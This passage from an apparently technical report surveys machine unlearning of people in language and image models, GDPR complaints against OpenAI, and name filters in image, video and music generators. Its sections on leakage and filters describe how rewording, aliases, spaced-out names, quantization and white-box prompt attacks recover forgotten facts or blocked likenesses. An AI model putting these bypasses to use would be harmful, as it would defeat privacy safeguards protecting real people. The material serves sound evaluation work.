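The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to changes from the original model. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely and the detail less likely.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) drops the refusal and keeps only the answer to avoid:

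loss = (2/β) × log(1 + [*p*(detail) / *p*₀(detail)]^β)

This loss cannot go below zero, and it pushes the model less as the detail becomes less likely. With β = 1, once the detail is a hundredth as likely as it was originally, each step pushes its log-probability down about a fiftieth as hard as the first step did. This makes a collapse less likely but does not prevent it. An NPO run in *Opt-Out* raised the forgetting score from the original model's 45.5 to 89.7, but scored 0.0 on retained knowledge.

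In the same test, instructing the model to refuse questions about the person raised the forgetting score to 64.8 without lowering the retained score. This may be the better option for a company that runs its own service, but like a filter, it gives no protection in a downloadable model.

All these methods suit stored facts better than inventions. Jansen points out in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that a hallucination, a false statement generated by a model, is new content and not a copy of an error in the training data. A developer can put one invented story about Kessling in the forget set and make the model unlikely to repeat it, but the model may then invent another. Training the model to answer "I don't know" comes closer to what she needs, but these refusals may reveal whom the developer made it forget. The attack in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned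 Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) identified the forgotten subjects with 100 percent accuracy in the paper's tests.

### What a model can still reveal after unlearning

*RWKU* was an early test on real people. Jin and colleagues chose the 200 people with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages from a list of famous people. They wrote 2,879 direct questions about them, 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, and 6,984 adversarial prompts, some of which used role play or asked for a fact in reverse. Another 11,379 questions covered related subjects that the model should still know.

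After unlearning, fill-in-the-blank and adversarial prompts still drew some facts out of Llama 3 and Phi-3 that direct questions no longer did. Unlearning also damaged the models' knowledge of related subjects. Making a model forget many people at once was much harder than making it forget one, and sometimes caused the model to collapse. A company that receives thousands of removal requests would face this problem.

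A model can still reveal a forgotten fact when a multi-step question approaches it through another fact. *Breaking Chains* (2024) applied the unlearning method NPO to Llama 3.1 8B and found that 90.0 percent of such questions still drew out the information afterward, compared with 98.1 percent before. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can no longer state Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent his country is on.

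Qian and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on three open-weight models, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books, so many of the questions were not about real people. Their forgetting score is

1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

The table gives the results for gradient ascent and NPO. A score of 100 percent means the model no longer answers any of the questions correctly, and 0 means unlearning made no difference. A reworded question refers to the person by an alias, a chained question combines two facts, and an elimination question requires the model to rule out the alternatives.

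| Model and method | Direct | Alias | Chained | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent | 72.0 | 69.1 | 82.8 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NPO | 71.9 | 59.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | 29.3 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, NPO | 28.4 | 24.1 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, gradient ascent | 17.6 | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, NPO | 58.9 | 50.0 | 65.9 | 15.9 |

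Forgetting was far from complete, even for direct questions. Questions that used aliases usually leaked a little more information. Chained questions were not consistently worse than direct ones, so the 90 percent figure in *Breaking Chains* seems less likely to hold generally. Elimination questions, however, leaked heavily almost everywhere. Some newer methods had the opposite weakness. After one of them was applied, Llama's accuracy on certain multi-step questions rose by more than half.

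One reason a model can still reveal an erased fact is that unlearning leaves related facts in place. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that the erased fact can be inferred from these even when the model has low confidence in them. If a model no longer reproduces Councillor Kessling's vote on a marina but can still report the 5–4 result and how the other eight councillors voted, it can infer hers.

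Erased facts can also return when a developer changes the model for unrelated reasons. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) gave unlearned models some further training. With a variant of NPO designed to withstand this, the score on the forgotten facts rose to 58 percent. The paper's own method lasted better. After 1,000 steps of retraining on two of the five forgotten topics, the model answered only 9 of 60 questions about the other three.

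Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision so that a model needs less memory, can have a similar effect. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34 and quantization then rounds it to one decimal place, the weight becomes 0.3, just as it would have without unlearning. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains that when the changes in a layer are too small to survive rounding, the quantized model can revert toward the original. Developers keep the changes small to avoid damaging the model, but smaller changes are more likely to be lost in rounding.

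*QUAIL* (2026) reports that quantization can restore at least 80 percent of the forgotten knowledge. Qian and colleagues found similar recovery in Llama 3.1 8B. Quantization brought back answers to 85.7 percent of the direct questions that the model had stopped answering after gradient ascent, and 82.3 percent after NPO. A method called PALU limited the recovery to 4.0 percent, but in their test on Wikidata facts it also halved the model's score on a reasoning test.

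Private details may behave differently from general knowledge. Hu and colleagues trained a model on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then made it forget some of them. Quantizing the model recovered little of the forgotten information. But after one form of gradient ascent, an audit with full access to the model's token probabilities recovered up to 97 percent of the postcodes, even though the model typically gave nonsense when asked for them directly. The training had made the probabilities of the correct characters unusually low, which left a recognizable trace. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect those probabilities in full, but an ordinary ChatGPT user cannot.

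*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) targets the model's internal activity rather than its answers. The method identifies activity linked to a real person or other subject, suppresses it, and trains the model to keep it suppressed. On Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced recovery by adversarial prompts from 63.89 to 20.15 percent, and leaks through aliases and keywords fell by roughly three quarters. This is real progress, but a recovery rate of about one in five is still too high for information such as a home address.

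### The European complaints

The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand correction or, in some circumstances, erasure. The privacy group noyb has twice used it to challenge OpenAI over false statements about individuals.

The first complaint went to the Austrian regulator in April 2024 on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him. ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for him, and OpenAI refused to correct or erase it. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it could block data in response to prompts with his name, but only by blocking all information about him. ChatGPT's name filter also stopped false claims about a person by blocking all information about them.

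The second complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, who asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint from noyb (2025), ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third, and received a 21-year sentence. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. Holmen wrote to OpenAI and received what noyb calls a "template-answer." In the complaint, noyb asked Norway's regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model, to restrict OpenAI's use of his data in the meantime, and to consider a fine.

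In that filing, noyb argued that the case belonged in Norway because OpenAI's Irish office had no real power over ChatGPT. But by June 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority. noyb still listed the complaint as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing it.

The regulator may first have to decide whether an invented statement counts as personal data. Jansen argued in an October 2026 publication that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The chatbot's answer about Holmen used his full name, included true details and presented the murders as fact, so there seems to be a strong case for treating it as personal data.

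noyb argues that blocking an answer is not enough, because the GDPR also covers data that a company processes internally and never shows to users. That argument works well if the model has stored a wrong date of birth for Schrems. But the murder story may never have been stored, and may only have been one of many continuations the model could produce after Holmen's name. OpenAI could fine-tune the model not to produce the story, but the unlearning tests suggest that this might suppress it without removing it. An order to fine-tune would therefore need to specify how to check the result, including after later changes to the model.

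Techdirt calls hard-coded name blocks perhaps the cheapest way to avoid nuisance legal threats, but neither sustainable nor sensible. It argues that liability should fall on people who publish a chatbot's output without checking it. Hood could then sue a newspaper that repeated the bribery claim, but the rule would do little for Holmen if a neighbor believed the murder story and never published it.

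### What web search changes

OpenAI later let ChatGPT search the web when someone asks who a person is. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that ChatGPT then stopped calling Holmen a murderer, although noyb warns that the false information may remain in the model. With search, the model can draw on retrieved pages when it answers, so it depends less on what it learned in training. When accurate pages exist, this can correct a fabricated claim without changing the model's weights.

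Search has the opposite effect for a person who wants true facts left out. Unlearning changes only the model's weights. If a model no longer reproduces Kessling's home address but retrieves a page that contains it, the unlearning methods described above would not stop the model from copying the address into its answer. The tests above measured what models could produce without searching, so they don't show how often this kind of leak happens.

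The company would have to check the retrieved pages or the finished answer, and again work out which Marta Kessling they concern. Search can make that harder, because the results may mix pages about several women with the same name. If the bakery once went bankrupt, an answer about the councillor could attribute the bankruptcy to her and link to an accurate article about someone else.

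## Blocking requests that name or describe a person

A service that generates images, video or music can screen the prompt before generating anything, but it has to predict from the words alone whether the result will look or sound like a protected person.

### Four ways to screen a prompt

The simplest screen searches each prompt for every name on a list, much as ChatGPT's name filter apparently did with answers. The search takes almost no time, even with a very long list, and it catches the exact name every time. It misses other spellings and all descriptions, and it also blocks prompts about other people with the same name.

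Normalization catches some of the other spellings by converting both the prompt and the list to a standard form before comparing them, for example by removing accents, capitals and stray spaces. The filter can also allow for typing errors by tolerating a small edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. "Marta Kessling" becomes "Martha Kissling" with one insertion and one substitution, so a filter that tolerates a distance of two would also block requests for anyone named Martha Kissling.

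Edit distance also poorly predicts what the generator will draw. A filter that allows two edits would catch both "Jolie Fuster" and "Thandie Newton." When Alper and colleagues used "Jolie Fuster," they got a picture of a stranger instead of Jodie Foster, but an image model treats "Thandie Newton" as nearly the same name as "Thandiwe Newton."

Text embeddings can catch some requests that share no letters with the name. The service converts the prompt into an embedding *u* and compares it with stored embeddings *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, made from the names and short descriptions of protected people. It blocks the request if

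largest cosine similarity between *u* and any *r* > threshold

The embedding of a request about the harbor-town councillor who voted on the marina might be close to that of the stored description of Kessling. However, the embedding reflects the subject of the whole prompt rather than the identity of the person in it. A request for a portrait of the man who lost an election to Kessling could therefore score higher than a request for Kessling herself inside a long paragraph about lighting and furniture. Lowering the threshold would catch more requests for Kessling in long prompts, but it would also wrongly block more requests for people connected to her.

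A language model can act as a judge that identifies from the prompt which real person, if any, the user means. By combining several clues, it can tell Kessling from her opponent. This requires running a second model on every request, which adds expense and delay. The judge also needs information about the person. Its training data probably included a lot about Daniel Craig and nothing about Kessling, so the company would have to supply a record of her office, looks and history. Processing thousands of such records for each request would be impractical, so a cheaper search would first have to pick out a few candidates, and the judge could not identify anyone that search missed.

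Even an accurate judge can be wrong about most of the requests it blocks, because so few requests involve a protected person. Suppose 100 of a million requests describe someone on the list. If the judge catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, it wrongly blocks about 1,000 requests, more than 90% of all those it blocks.

Companies rarely disclose which of these methods they use. Google Cloud documents several layers for its image service. The model may refuse, one filter may block the prompt, and another may block the finished image. The service's error codes include a "Celebrity" category, with one code for prompts and another for images. For the video model Veo, Google Cloud describes a similar filter that exempts approved projects.

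The prompt filter can block harmless requests. In the forum post *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, the developer mkcoder described asking Google's image model for a close-up of a man named John Smith with brown hair and a suit. The service returned the code that Google lists for celebrity prompts. A reply suggested that the model might associate the name with known people. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but a filter that blocks "John Smith" is likely to affect many users.

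### Why a description can produce a face

An image generator learns from pictures paired with text, which may identify an actor by a film role or a politician by an office, with or without a name. Training can therefore link the person's face to the description as well as the name. When a user enters only the description, the model converts it into embeddings that steer the picture toward the same face, but a filter that searches the prompt for listed names finds no match.

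*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested models that developers had altered to stop producing 206 chosen people and things, including 50 celebrities. The test requests used names first, then nicknames and descriptions. Most of the alteration methods worked noticeably worse against the indirect requests, which suggests that they had weakened the link between a name and its subject but left links from other wording in place.

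A famous face can also appear when nobody asks for it. In the forum thread *My AI-generated image looks like Jennifer Lawrence?*, a user describes uploading a picture of a friend seen from behind and asking Google's tool to turn her around and create a face. To the user, the result looked like Jennifer Lawrence, and the tool then refused for a while to edit it. The request didn't refer to the actress, so only a check on the finished picture, not a prompt screen, could have prevented this.

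### What fourteen image models refused and produced

In a July 2026 report, Hoag and colleagues, researchers at Sony's AI and corporate divisions, measured both refusals and recognizable results. The report covered fourteen models, 46 celebrities, and 155 fictional characters and company logos. Three of the models, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Sigma, were downloadable. The researchers used APIs in March 2026 to access the other eleven, which came from Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Runway and Stability AI. The OpenAI models were DALL·E 3 and GPT Image 1, so the results don't cover the company's newer ChatGPT Images models.

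Each person, character or logo had nine prompts:

- **Direct:** one prompt gave the name with a short label, such as the person's occupation.
- **Diluted:** two prompts added up to 60 words about appearance to the name. Dilution tests whether extra detail distracts a filter.
- **Described:** four prompts left out the name and described the appearance, two in about 30 words and two in about 60.
- **Keywords:** two prompts listed up to 50 visual attributes without the name.

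A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the descriptions and keywords, and software rejected any that contained the name or a known alias. The researchers requested two pictures for each prompt unless the service refused the first. They counted refusals from the services' error codes, which did not show whether a prompt filter or an image filter had caused the refusal.

Another model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, graded the pictures by checking for any recognizable celebrity, character or logo. On 14,809 pictures that people had labeled, it was right 67.7 percent of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 53.5 percent of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that were correct with the share of real cases it found, was 0.71 out of 1. The grader also had no information about whom the prompt had requested, so a picture of the wrong actor could count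 as recognizable. Because of these limits, small differences between models are not very informative.

Amazon's two models and Runway's Gen-4 Image were the strictest. They refused nearly every request that named a person or character, and most of the named requests they allowed were for logos. Dilution did not reduce their refusals. Google's Imagen 3 and 4 refused at most about 5 percent of all celebrity requests, even though Google's guidelines describe celebrity checks on both prompts and images. This may be partly because Google's filter targets photorealistic pictures, while the named prompts asked only for "a depiction." Still, mkcoder's experience with John Smith suggests that Google's filter can block a harmless name and let many celebrity requests through.

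The next table shows the average results across all fourteen models for prompts without names. The figures are percentages of requests.

| Subject | Refused, 60-word description | Recognizable, 60-word description | Refused, keywords | Recognizable, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 6 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Logos | 2 | 31 | 1 | 34 |
| Superheroes and villains | 15 | 48 | 15 | 47 |
| Comic, cartoon and manga characters | 9 | 27 | 8 | 27 |
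| Video game characters | 8 | 28 | 8 | 28 |

Descriptions produced recognizable superheroes about six times as often as recognizable celebrities. A writer can specify a superhero's costume in a few words, but an equally short description of someone's hair, eyes and jaw fits thousands of people. Hoag and colleagues acknowledge that some of their celebrity descriptions were generic. They also mention that developers may have removed celebrities from the training data or altered faces in outputs.

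The low figure for celebrities doesn't show that the filters work, because FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Sigma refused nothing and still only 1 to 4 percent of their results for described celebrities were recognizable. Imagen 4, which has filters, reached 20 percent with both lengths of description. The test probably also understates what a user who knows the person could achieve, since the descriptions were about looks, and a person's office or best-known role may identify them much more precisely.

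Some services do more than match names. Google's Nano Banana refused 39 percent of the 30-word celebrity descriptions and 34 percent of the 60-word ones, but only 4 percent of the keyword lists. Its recognizable results were twice as common with keyword lists (16 percent) as with 60-word descriptions (8 percent). Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused 18 percent of the shorter descriptions, 39 percent of the longer ones and 23 percent of the keyword lists. A company that tested its screen with only one style of description could badly misjudge how well it works. Nano Banana's figures are less certain than the others because it had no specific code for blocked content, so the researchers had to infer refusals from a general error.

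Fame had little effect on refusals. Across all categories, services refused the more popular subjects 1.2 times as often as the less popular ones, but produced recognizable versions of them 1.7 times as often. The second ratio may be too high because the grader was also more likely to recognize famous subjects.

The test for Daniel Craig sent four types of prompt to all fourteen models, for a total of 56 requests, and left out the 60-word description. The models refused 7 requests (12.5 percent) and produced 19 recognizable results (34 percent). Twelve of the 56 requests went to downloadable models that never refuse, so the hosted services refused 7 of 44, or 16 percent.

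Half of the 56 prompts contained Craig's name, so neither rate measures indirect descriptions alone. The description and the keywords also gave him dark hair, although he is blond, and neither mentioned a film. The same kind of gallery for Wonder Woman had 15 refusals and 40 recognizable results. Hoag and colleagues present these galleries as illustrations, and the celebrity averages are better evidence about real people.

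### NewsGuard's tests of Sora

Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, report that OpenAI's video service, Sora, blocked prompts containing the name of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On October 10, 2025, researchers at NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, replaced his name with a short reference to his wartime role rather than a description of his appearance. Sora made videos of a man resembling him in military-style clothing outside a large villa.

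Sora blocked the same prompt on October 15 and 16, when NewsGuard tried it from several accounts. It also blocked prompts that described Donald Trump and Elon Musk by their careers and backgrounds. OpenAI may have strengthened its screening after October 10, or Sora may have responded differently from one attempt to the next. NewsGuard does not report enough attempts to tell. The tests show that blocking Zelensky's name was not enough on October 10, and that Sora could block at least some descriptions.

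NewsGuard's headline figure of 80 percent comes from a different experiment, in which Sora made videos supporting 16 of 20 false news claims, 11 of them on the first attempt. The researchers excluded claims centered on named public officials, so the figure does not measure how often Sora fails to protect real people.

### Artist names in music generators

Music services often screen for names too. Stability AI's *Why Was My Prompt Flagged?* explains that its music tool, Stable Audio, screens the prompt before generating anything and may block a real person's name even if the user wants only inspiration. It recommends describing the genre, era, instruments or production style instead. Suno's help pages list the names of famous artists and other people among the things that can make a request fail.

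Soon after record companies sued Suno in June 2024, a reporter found gaps in its filter. According to GZERO Media's *A legal battle awaits AI songwriters*, Suno rejected Lauryn Hill's name with its usual honorific but accepted it without the honorific. It also rejected the band name Bon Iver but accepted the name of the band's lead singer. Both failures could come from a list that lacked common aliases. However, neither song sounded like the artist, so the service did not produce the imitations the filter was meant to prevent.

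Udio, a rival service, appears to have had a more serious spelling failure. Record companies alleged in 2024 that it imitated Mariah Carey's singing when they put spaces between the letters of her name and supplied her lyrics. Udio attributed similar songs to a bug that it had already fixed. Removing spaces before checking a prompt for names should catch this variant, but it would not catch a description of her voice.

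UMG Recordings' *Proposed Second Amended Complaint* (2026) against Suno gives many examples of prompts that describe an artist. Before suing, the record companies prompted Suno with song lyrics and details such as the decade, genre and type of singer. They obtained 29 songs that they say contain the style of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode," and one of the prompts they disclose for those songs does not name him. Suno also accepted some prompts that named artists, including Jerry Lee Lewis. The companies also allege that a prompt giving only a decade and a style produced vocals that even a devoted ABBA fan would struggle to tell from the band's.

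These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, and the complaint does not say how many attempts failed. Most of the detailed examples concern melodies, which the supplied lyrics may have helped to reproduce. The ABBA example is more relevant to protecting a person because it concerns the voices, but the complaint includes no listening test. Suno's *Safety Center* now describes checks that compare users' submissions with existing recordings and lyrics. Those checks might block a famous lyric, but a new lyric sung in a familiar voice would give them nothing to match.

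Another option is to prevent the model from learning the names. Moises' *Can I prompt AI Studio with an artist or song name* explains that the company did not use artists' names in training, so its music models don't recognize them. This avoids having to maintain a list of aliases. But if the artists' recordings are in the training data, the right description might still produce one of their voices.

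### Testing whether a model knows a face

A name is dangerous in an image prompt only if the model can connect it to the person's face. Alper and colleagues devised a way to test this without a photograph of the person or access to the model's internals. The tester asks for four pictures of the named person and converts the faces into embeddings *e*₁ to *e*₄, each with length 1. If *m* is the average of the four embeddings, their dispersion is

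δ = (|*e*₁ − *m*|² + |*e*₂ − *m*|² + |*e*₃ − *m*|² + |*e*₄ − *m*|²) / 4

A model that has learned the face should generate roughly the same person each time, which makes δ small. δ is 0.15 if every pair of faces has a cosine similarity of 0.8, and 0.60 if every pair has a similarity of 0.2.

Dispersion can be misleading because some models draw similar faces regardless of the name. The researchers therefore added a second measure, which compares the average face for one name with the average faces for the other names and records the highest similarity. A model that hasn't learned a person's face tends to generate one from the gender, ethnicity and age that the name suggests, so many unfamiliar names produce similar faces. A learned face should be more distinctive.

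To evaluate the test, the researchers had it distinguish 1,269 real names from slightly altered versions. Its score was the probability that it would rank a random real name as more familiar than a random altered one, so guessing would score 0.5. The test scored 0.86 on the base version of the image model Stable Diffusion XL, with 0.95 for the more famous half of the people and 0.76 for the less famous half. The corresponding scores for Flux1-Dev were 0.78, 0.89 and 0.64.

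For the least famous tenth, the four models scored between 0.41 and 0.56, about what guessing would achieve. The models treated these people's names much like invented ones, even though these people all had English Wikipedia pages. A town councillor without a page is probably even less familiar to such models.

Models also differ in which faces they can reproduce. The Stable Diffusion XL models generated faces resembling the actress Casey Wilson, with similarities above 0.37 to her photograph, while the Flux models generated faces that did not resemble her, with similarities below 0.07. A company would therefore have to repeat the test whenever it changed its model.

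The test is not reliable enough to settle an individual case. It depends on a face-recognition program whose similarity scores matched human judgments less closely for some groups. The correlation was 0.65 for men and 0.47 for women, and 0.74 for White people, 0.44 for Black people and 0.36 for Asian people. The test also does not account for people who share a name. A company that already has Kessling's photograph in its registry can reduce the guesswork by comparing the generated faces with it, although the comparison would still depend on the same program.

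### What prompt screening can do for private people

If an image model does not know Kessling's face, blocking her name in text-only requests prevents few or no likenesses of her, but it still blocks requests for the bakery owner who shares her name. A description of Kessling's looks and office would probably also produce an invented woman, so an elaborate judge would add little protection against copying her face.

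The company still has reasons to screen Kessling's name. A picture of a stranger taking a bribe could harm her if someone posts it with her name and viewers don't know what she looks like. That picture would not count as a failure if the company promised only to protect her likeness. But if it promised not to make false depictions of her, whatever face they show, the name and the alleged conduct matter even when the model wasn't trained on images of her. The company could reduce wrongful blocks by acting only when the prompt also mentions her town or office, but it would then miss requests that give only her name.

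A protected person's name is more useful to a filter when the user also uploads a photograph, because the name may reveal who is in the picture. But the user can leave the name out.

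## Erasing a person from an image or video model

When a company filters names from prompts, its model can still depict the people whose names are blocked. Concept erasure tries to remove those people from the model itself. If it worked perfectly, no prompt would produce their faces, so the company wouldn't need to anticipate every nickname or description. In practice, most methods use a person's name to identify what to erase, and the model can often still produce the face in other ways.

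### How a name steers a picture

Given the prompt "a photo of Henry Cavill waving," which names a British actor, the model splits the text into tokens, and a component called the text encoder turns each token into an embedding. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the 2022 model used in most of the experiments below, each token can draw on information from the tokens before it, according to *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The embedding for "waving" can therefore carry information about Cavill, but the embedding for "photo" cannot.

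As the model removes noise from the picture, its cross-attention layers bring in the text. For each small region, a layer computes a list of numbers *q*, which represents what the region contains so far. For each token *j*, with embedding τ*ⱼ*, it computes two more lists:

key *kⱼ* = *W*ₖ τ*ⱼ*  and  value *vⱼ* = *W*ᵥ τ*ⱼ*

Here *W*ₖ and *W*ᵥ are grids of numbers that the model learned in training. The region then receives a weighted average of the values, in which the weight of token *j* is proportional to exp(*q* · *kⱼ* / √*d*) and *d* is the length of a key. A token's key therefore determines how much of its value the region receives. Where a head is forming, the tokens for "Henry Cavill" get large weights, and their values push the noise prediction toward his face.

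### Two ways to break the link

Many current methods build on two that Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published: ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) in 2023 and UCE (Unified Concept Editing) in 2024. ESD fine-tunes the model to predict different noise when the prompt contains the name. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, give a general form for methods of this kind:

loss = |ε′(*z*, *t*, name) − ε(*z*, *t*, anchor)|² + |ε′(*z*, *t*, other) − ε(*z*, *t*, other)|²

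Here *z* is the noisy picture, *t* is the current step, ε is the original model's noise prediction, and ε′ is the prediction of the model being trained. The anchor is a harmless substitute such as "a man," and "other" stands for people and things the developer wants to keep. The first term falls as the model's output for the name becomes more like its output for the anchor. The second, which some methods omit, penalizes changes to everything else. ESD sets its target by negative guidance, which takes the prediction made without the name and moves it in the direction opposite to the name's effect.

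UCE skips the pictures and rewrites the cross-attention weights directly. If *W* is the original *W*ₖ or *W*ᵥ, it looks for the new grid *W*′ that minimizes

Σ |*W*′τ(name) − *W*τ(anchor)|² + Σ |*W*′τ(other) − *W*τ(other)|²

The first sum covers every name to erase, and the second covers everything on the list to keep. Because the expression is quadratic in *W*′, setting its derivative to zero gives the answer in one calculation, with no training:

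*W*′ = [Σ *W*τ(anchor)τ(name)ᵀ + Σ *W*τ(other)τ(other)ᵀ] × [Σ τ(name)τ(name)ᵀ + Σ τ(other)τ(other)ᵀ]⁻¹

The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ⁻¹ denotes the matrix inverse.

As a toy example, suppose each embedding has only two numbers, one for "a man's face" and one for "Cavill's particular features." Cavill's name is (1, 1), "a man" is (1, 0), and the original *W* leaves both unchanged. The developer wants *W*′ to turn (1, 1) into (1, 0) and keep (1, 0) as it is. The formula gives a *W*′ that copies the first number and sets the second to zero. After the edit, "Henry Cavill" produces the same value as "a man," so the model draws some other man waving.

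If another actor looks a little like Cavill and has the embedding (1, 0.3), the edit turns his embedding into (1, 0) as well, so he loses the features he shares with Cavill. Adding him to the list to keep cannot fully repair this, because (1, 0.3) is an exact mixture of the two embeddings whose outputs the developer has already fixed. Real embeddings are much longer (768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4), which leaves far more room to separate people. But once the two lists together contain more than 768 entries, *W*′ generally cannot satisfy every condition exactly.

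### Erasing up to ten celebrities

Farashah and colleagues retrain only the text encoder and leave the image-generating part of the model unchanged. Their method, TEA, pairs prompts that contain a celebrity's name with similar prompts that don't. A small discriminator network learns to tell the two kinds apart from their embeddings, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. A second term in the encoder's training keeps the embeddings of the name-free prompts close to their original values.

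TEA mathematically guarantees a limit on how much more often prompts with a celebrity's name can produce that celebrity than prompts without it. If the best possible classifier labels 60 percent of the prompts with the name as "named" and wrongly labels 50 percent of the prompts without it the same way, the limit is the gap between those rates, 10 percentage points. The guarantee covers only the range of prompts for which someone has measured the gap, so an attacker can look for prompts outside that range.

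The researchers erased one, five or ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested each version with 2,750 prompts, 250 for the erased people and 2,500 for 100 others. They used the GIPHY Celebrity Detector to identify the faces. After erasure with TEA, the detector recognized the erased people in under 1 percent of pictures in all three settings. Recognition of the other 100 fell from 89.8 percent in the original model to 89.7 percent with one person erased and 82.6 percent with ten. GLoCE, a rival method that adds a small module for each erased person, kept recognition of the others close to the original, but with five or ten people erased, the detector still recognized them in 5.2 percent of their pictures. In those two settings, GLoCE slightly beat TEA on a score that combines erasing the chosen people with preserving the others.

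A method can score well on such a test by producing pictures without a face, so the researchers also checked how often a face appeared. When prompted for erased people, TEA produced a face at least 96.8 percent of the time, GLoCE and UCE more than 98 percent, and ESD only 66.0 to 73.6 percent. Part of ESD's apparent success therefore came from failing to draw a person at all, which would be a poor result for a user whose prompt also had a legitimate purpose.

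The ranking changed when the researchers attacked the versions with ten people erased. Both attacks were white-box, meaning the attacker could inspect the model's weights while searching for prompts that would bring a face back. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the detector recognized an erased celebrity.

| Method | UnlearnDiff attack | Ring-A-Bell attack |
|---|---|---|
| TEA | 4.0 | 0.8 |
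| DES | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| GLoCE | 38.0 | 14.0 |
| UCE | 76.0 | 8.4 |
| ESD | 92.0 | 16.0 |

GLoCE's modules act only when the picture's internal features resemble the erased person closely enough to open a gate. This protects the model's images of everyone else, but an attack might produce the erased person's face without opening the gate. The three methods most resistant to attack all change the text encoder.

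The UnlearnDiff column is based on only 50 pictures per method. TEA failed on two (4.0 percent), and AdvUnlearn and DES each failed on three (6.0 percent), so the test doesn't establish which of them is best. TEA's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent. The gap between TEA and GLoCE, which failed on 19 pictures, is much more convincing.

The test also covered only attackers who don't change the model's weights, and Farashah and colleagues say their work doesn't cover those who retrain the model to recover a face. TEA has a simpler weakness if the model can be downloaded. It doesn't change the part that draws the image, so anyone who restores the original text encoder should get the original faces back.

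### Recovering a face without the text

Das and colleagues found that erased models could rebuild photographs of public figures from an empty prompt, which suggested that the faces were still in the models. *VisualErase* tests this idea with an attack called TINA+, which also uses inversion, working back from a picture to its noise, and doesn't rely on the prompt. The table shows the percentage of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in which the GIPHY detector recognized the singer Taylor Swift, before and after each of three methods erased her.

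| Test | Original model | ESD | STEREO | VisualErase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 100 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| PEZ | 38 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MMA | 42 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 56 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| P4D | 100 | 98 | 0 | 4 |
| UnlearnDiff | 100 | 98 | 0 | 8 |
| CCE | 84 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| TINA+ (no text) | 100 | 96 | 94 | 6 |

STEREO repeatedly searches for wording that recovers the erased person, then trains the model against it. When used to erase Swift, it stopped all six attacks that work through prompts or their embeddings, but failed 94 percent of the time when the attack didn't use text. A developer who ran only the first six would have wrongly concluded that the model could no longer generate Swift.

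If inversion starts from a picture of Swift, the 94 percent may partly reflect the model's ability to redraw almost any face, rather than retained information about hers. This distinction matters for deciding whether her likeness has been erased from the model, but much less to Swift if someone can upload her photograph and get her face back.

The method in *VisualErase* trains on pictures as well as words. The researchers took 50 pictures of Swift and replaced her face in each with that of an invented woman, while keeping the pose, clothing and scene. They then added noise to the original picture and trained the model to predict

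target noise = (noisy picture of Swift − √*a* × edited picture) / √(1 − *a*)

This is the noise formula from the start of the report, rearranged, and *a* is again the share of the picture that remains. It gives the noise that would have to be removed from the noisy Swift picture to leave the invented woman. The model learns to predict this noise both with the prompt and with an empty prompt. A further term keeps its predictions for the edited pictures close to those of the original model.

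Training with an empty prompt seems to provide most of the protection against TINA+, although the evidence comes from erasing Van Gogh's painting style. The attack recovered the style in 66 percent of attempts after training only with non-empty prompts, compared with 2 percent after training only with empty ones. The method's best result, a recovery rate of 0 percent under all seven attacks, was also for Van Gogh. For Swift, the highest rate was 8 percent.

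### Damage to other people

Changing a model to erase one person's face can alter other faces, because the model uses much of the same computation to generate them all. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) try to remove only what distinguishes the erased person. Their method, CARE, edits the values inside the cross-attention layers during generation and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

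An earlier method, AdaVD, takes the value *t* for the erased name and subtracts from every similar value *v* the part that points in the same direction. CARE first corrects the direction, using a small set of people to keep:

*d* = (*BᵀB* / *M* + γ*I*)⁻¹ *t*

*v*′ = *v* − *g* × [(*d* · *v*) / (*d* · *d*)] *d*

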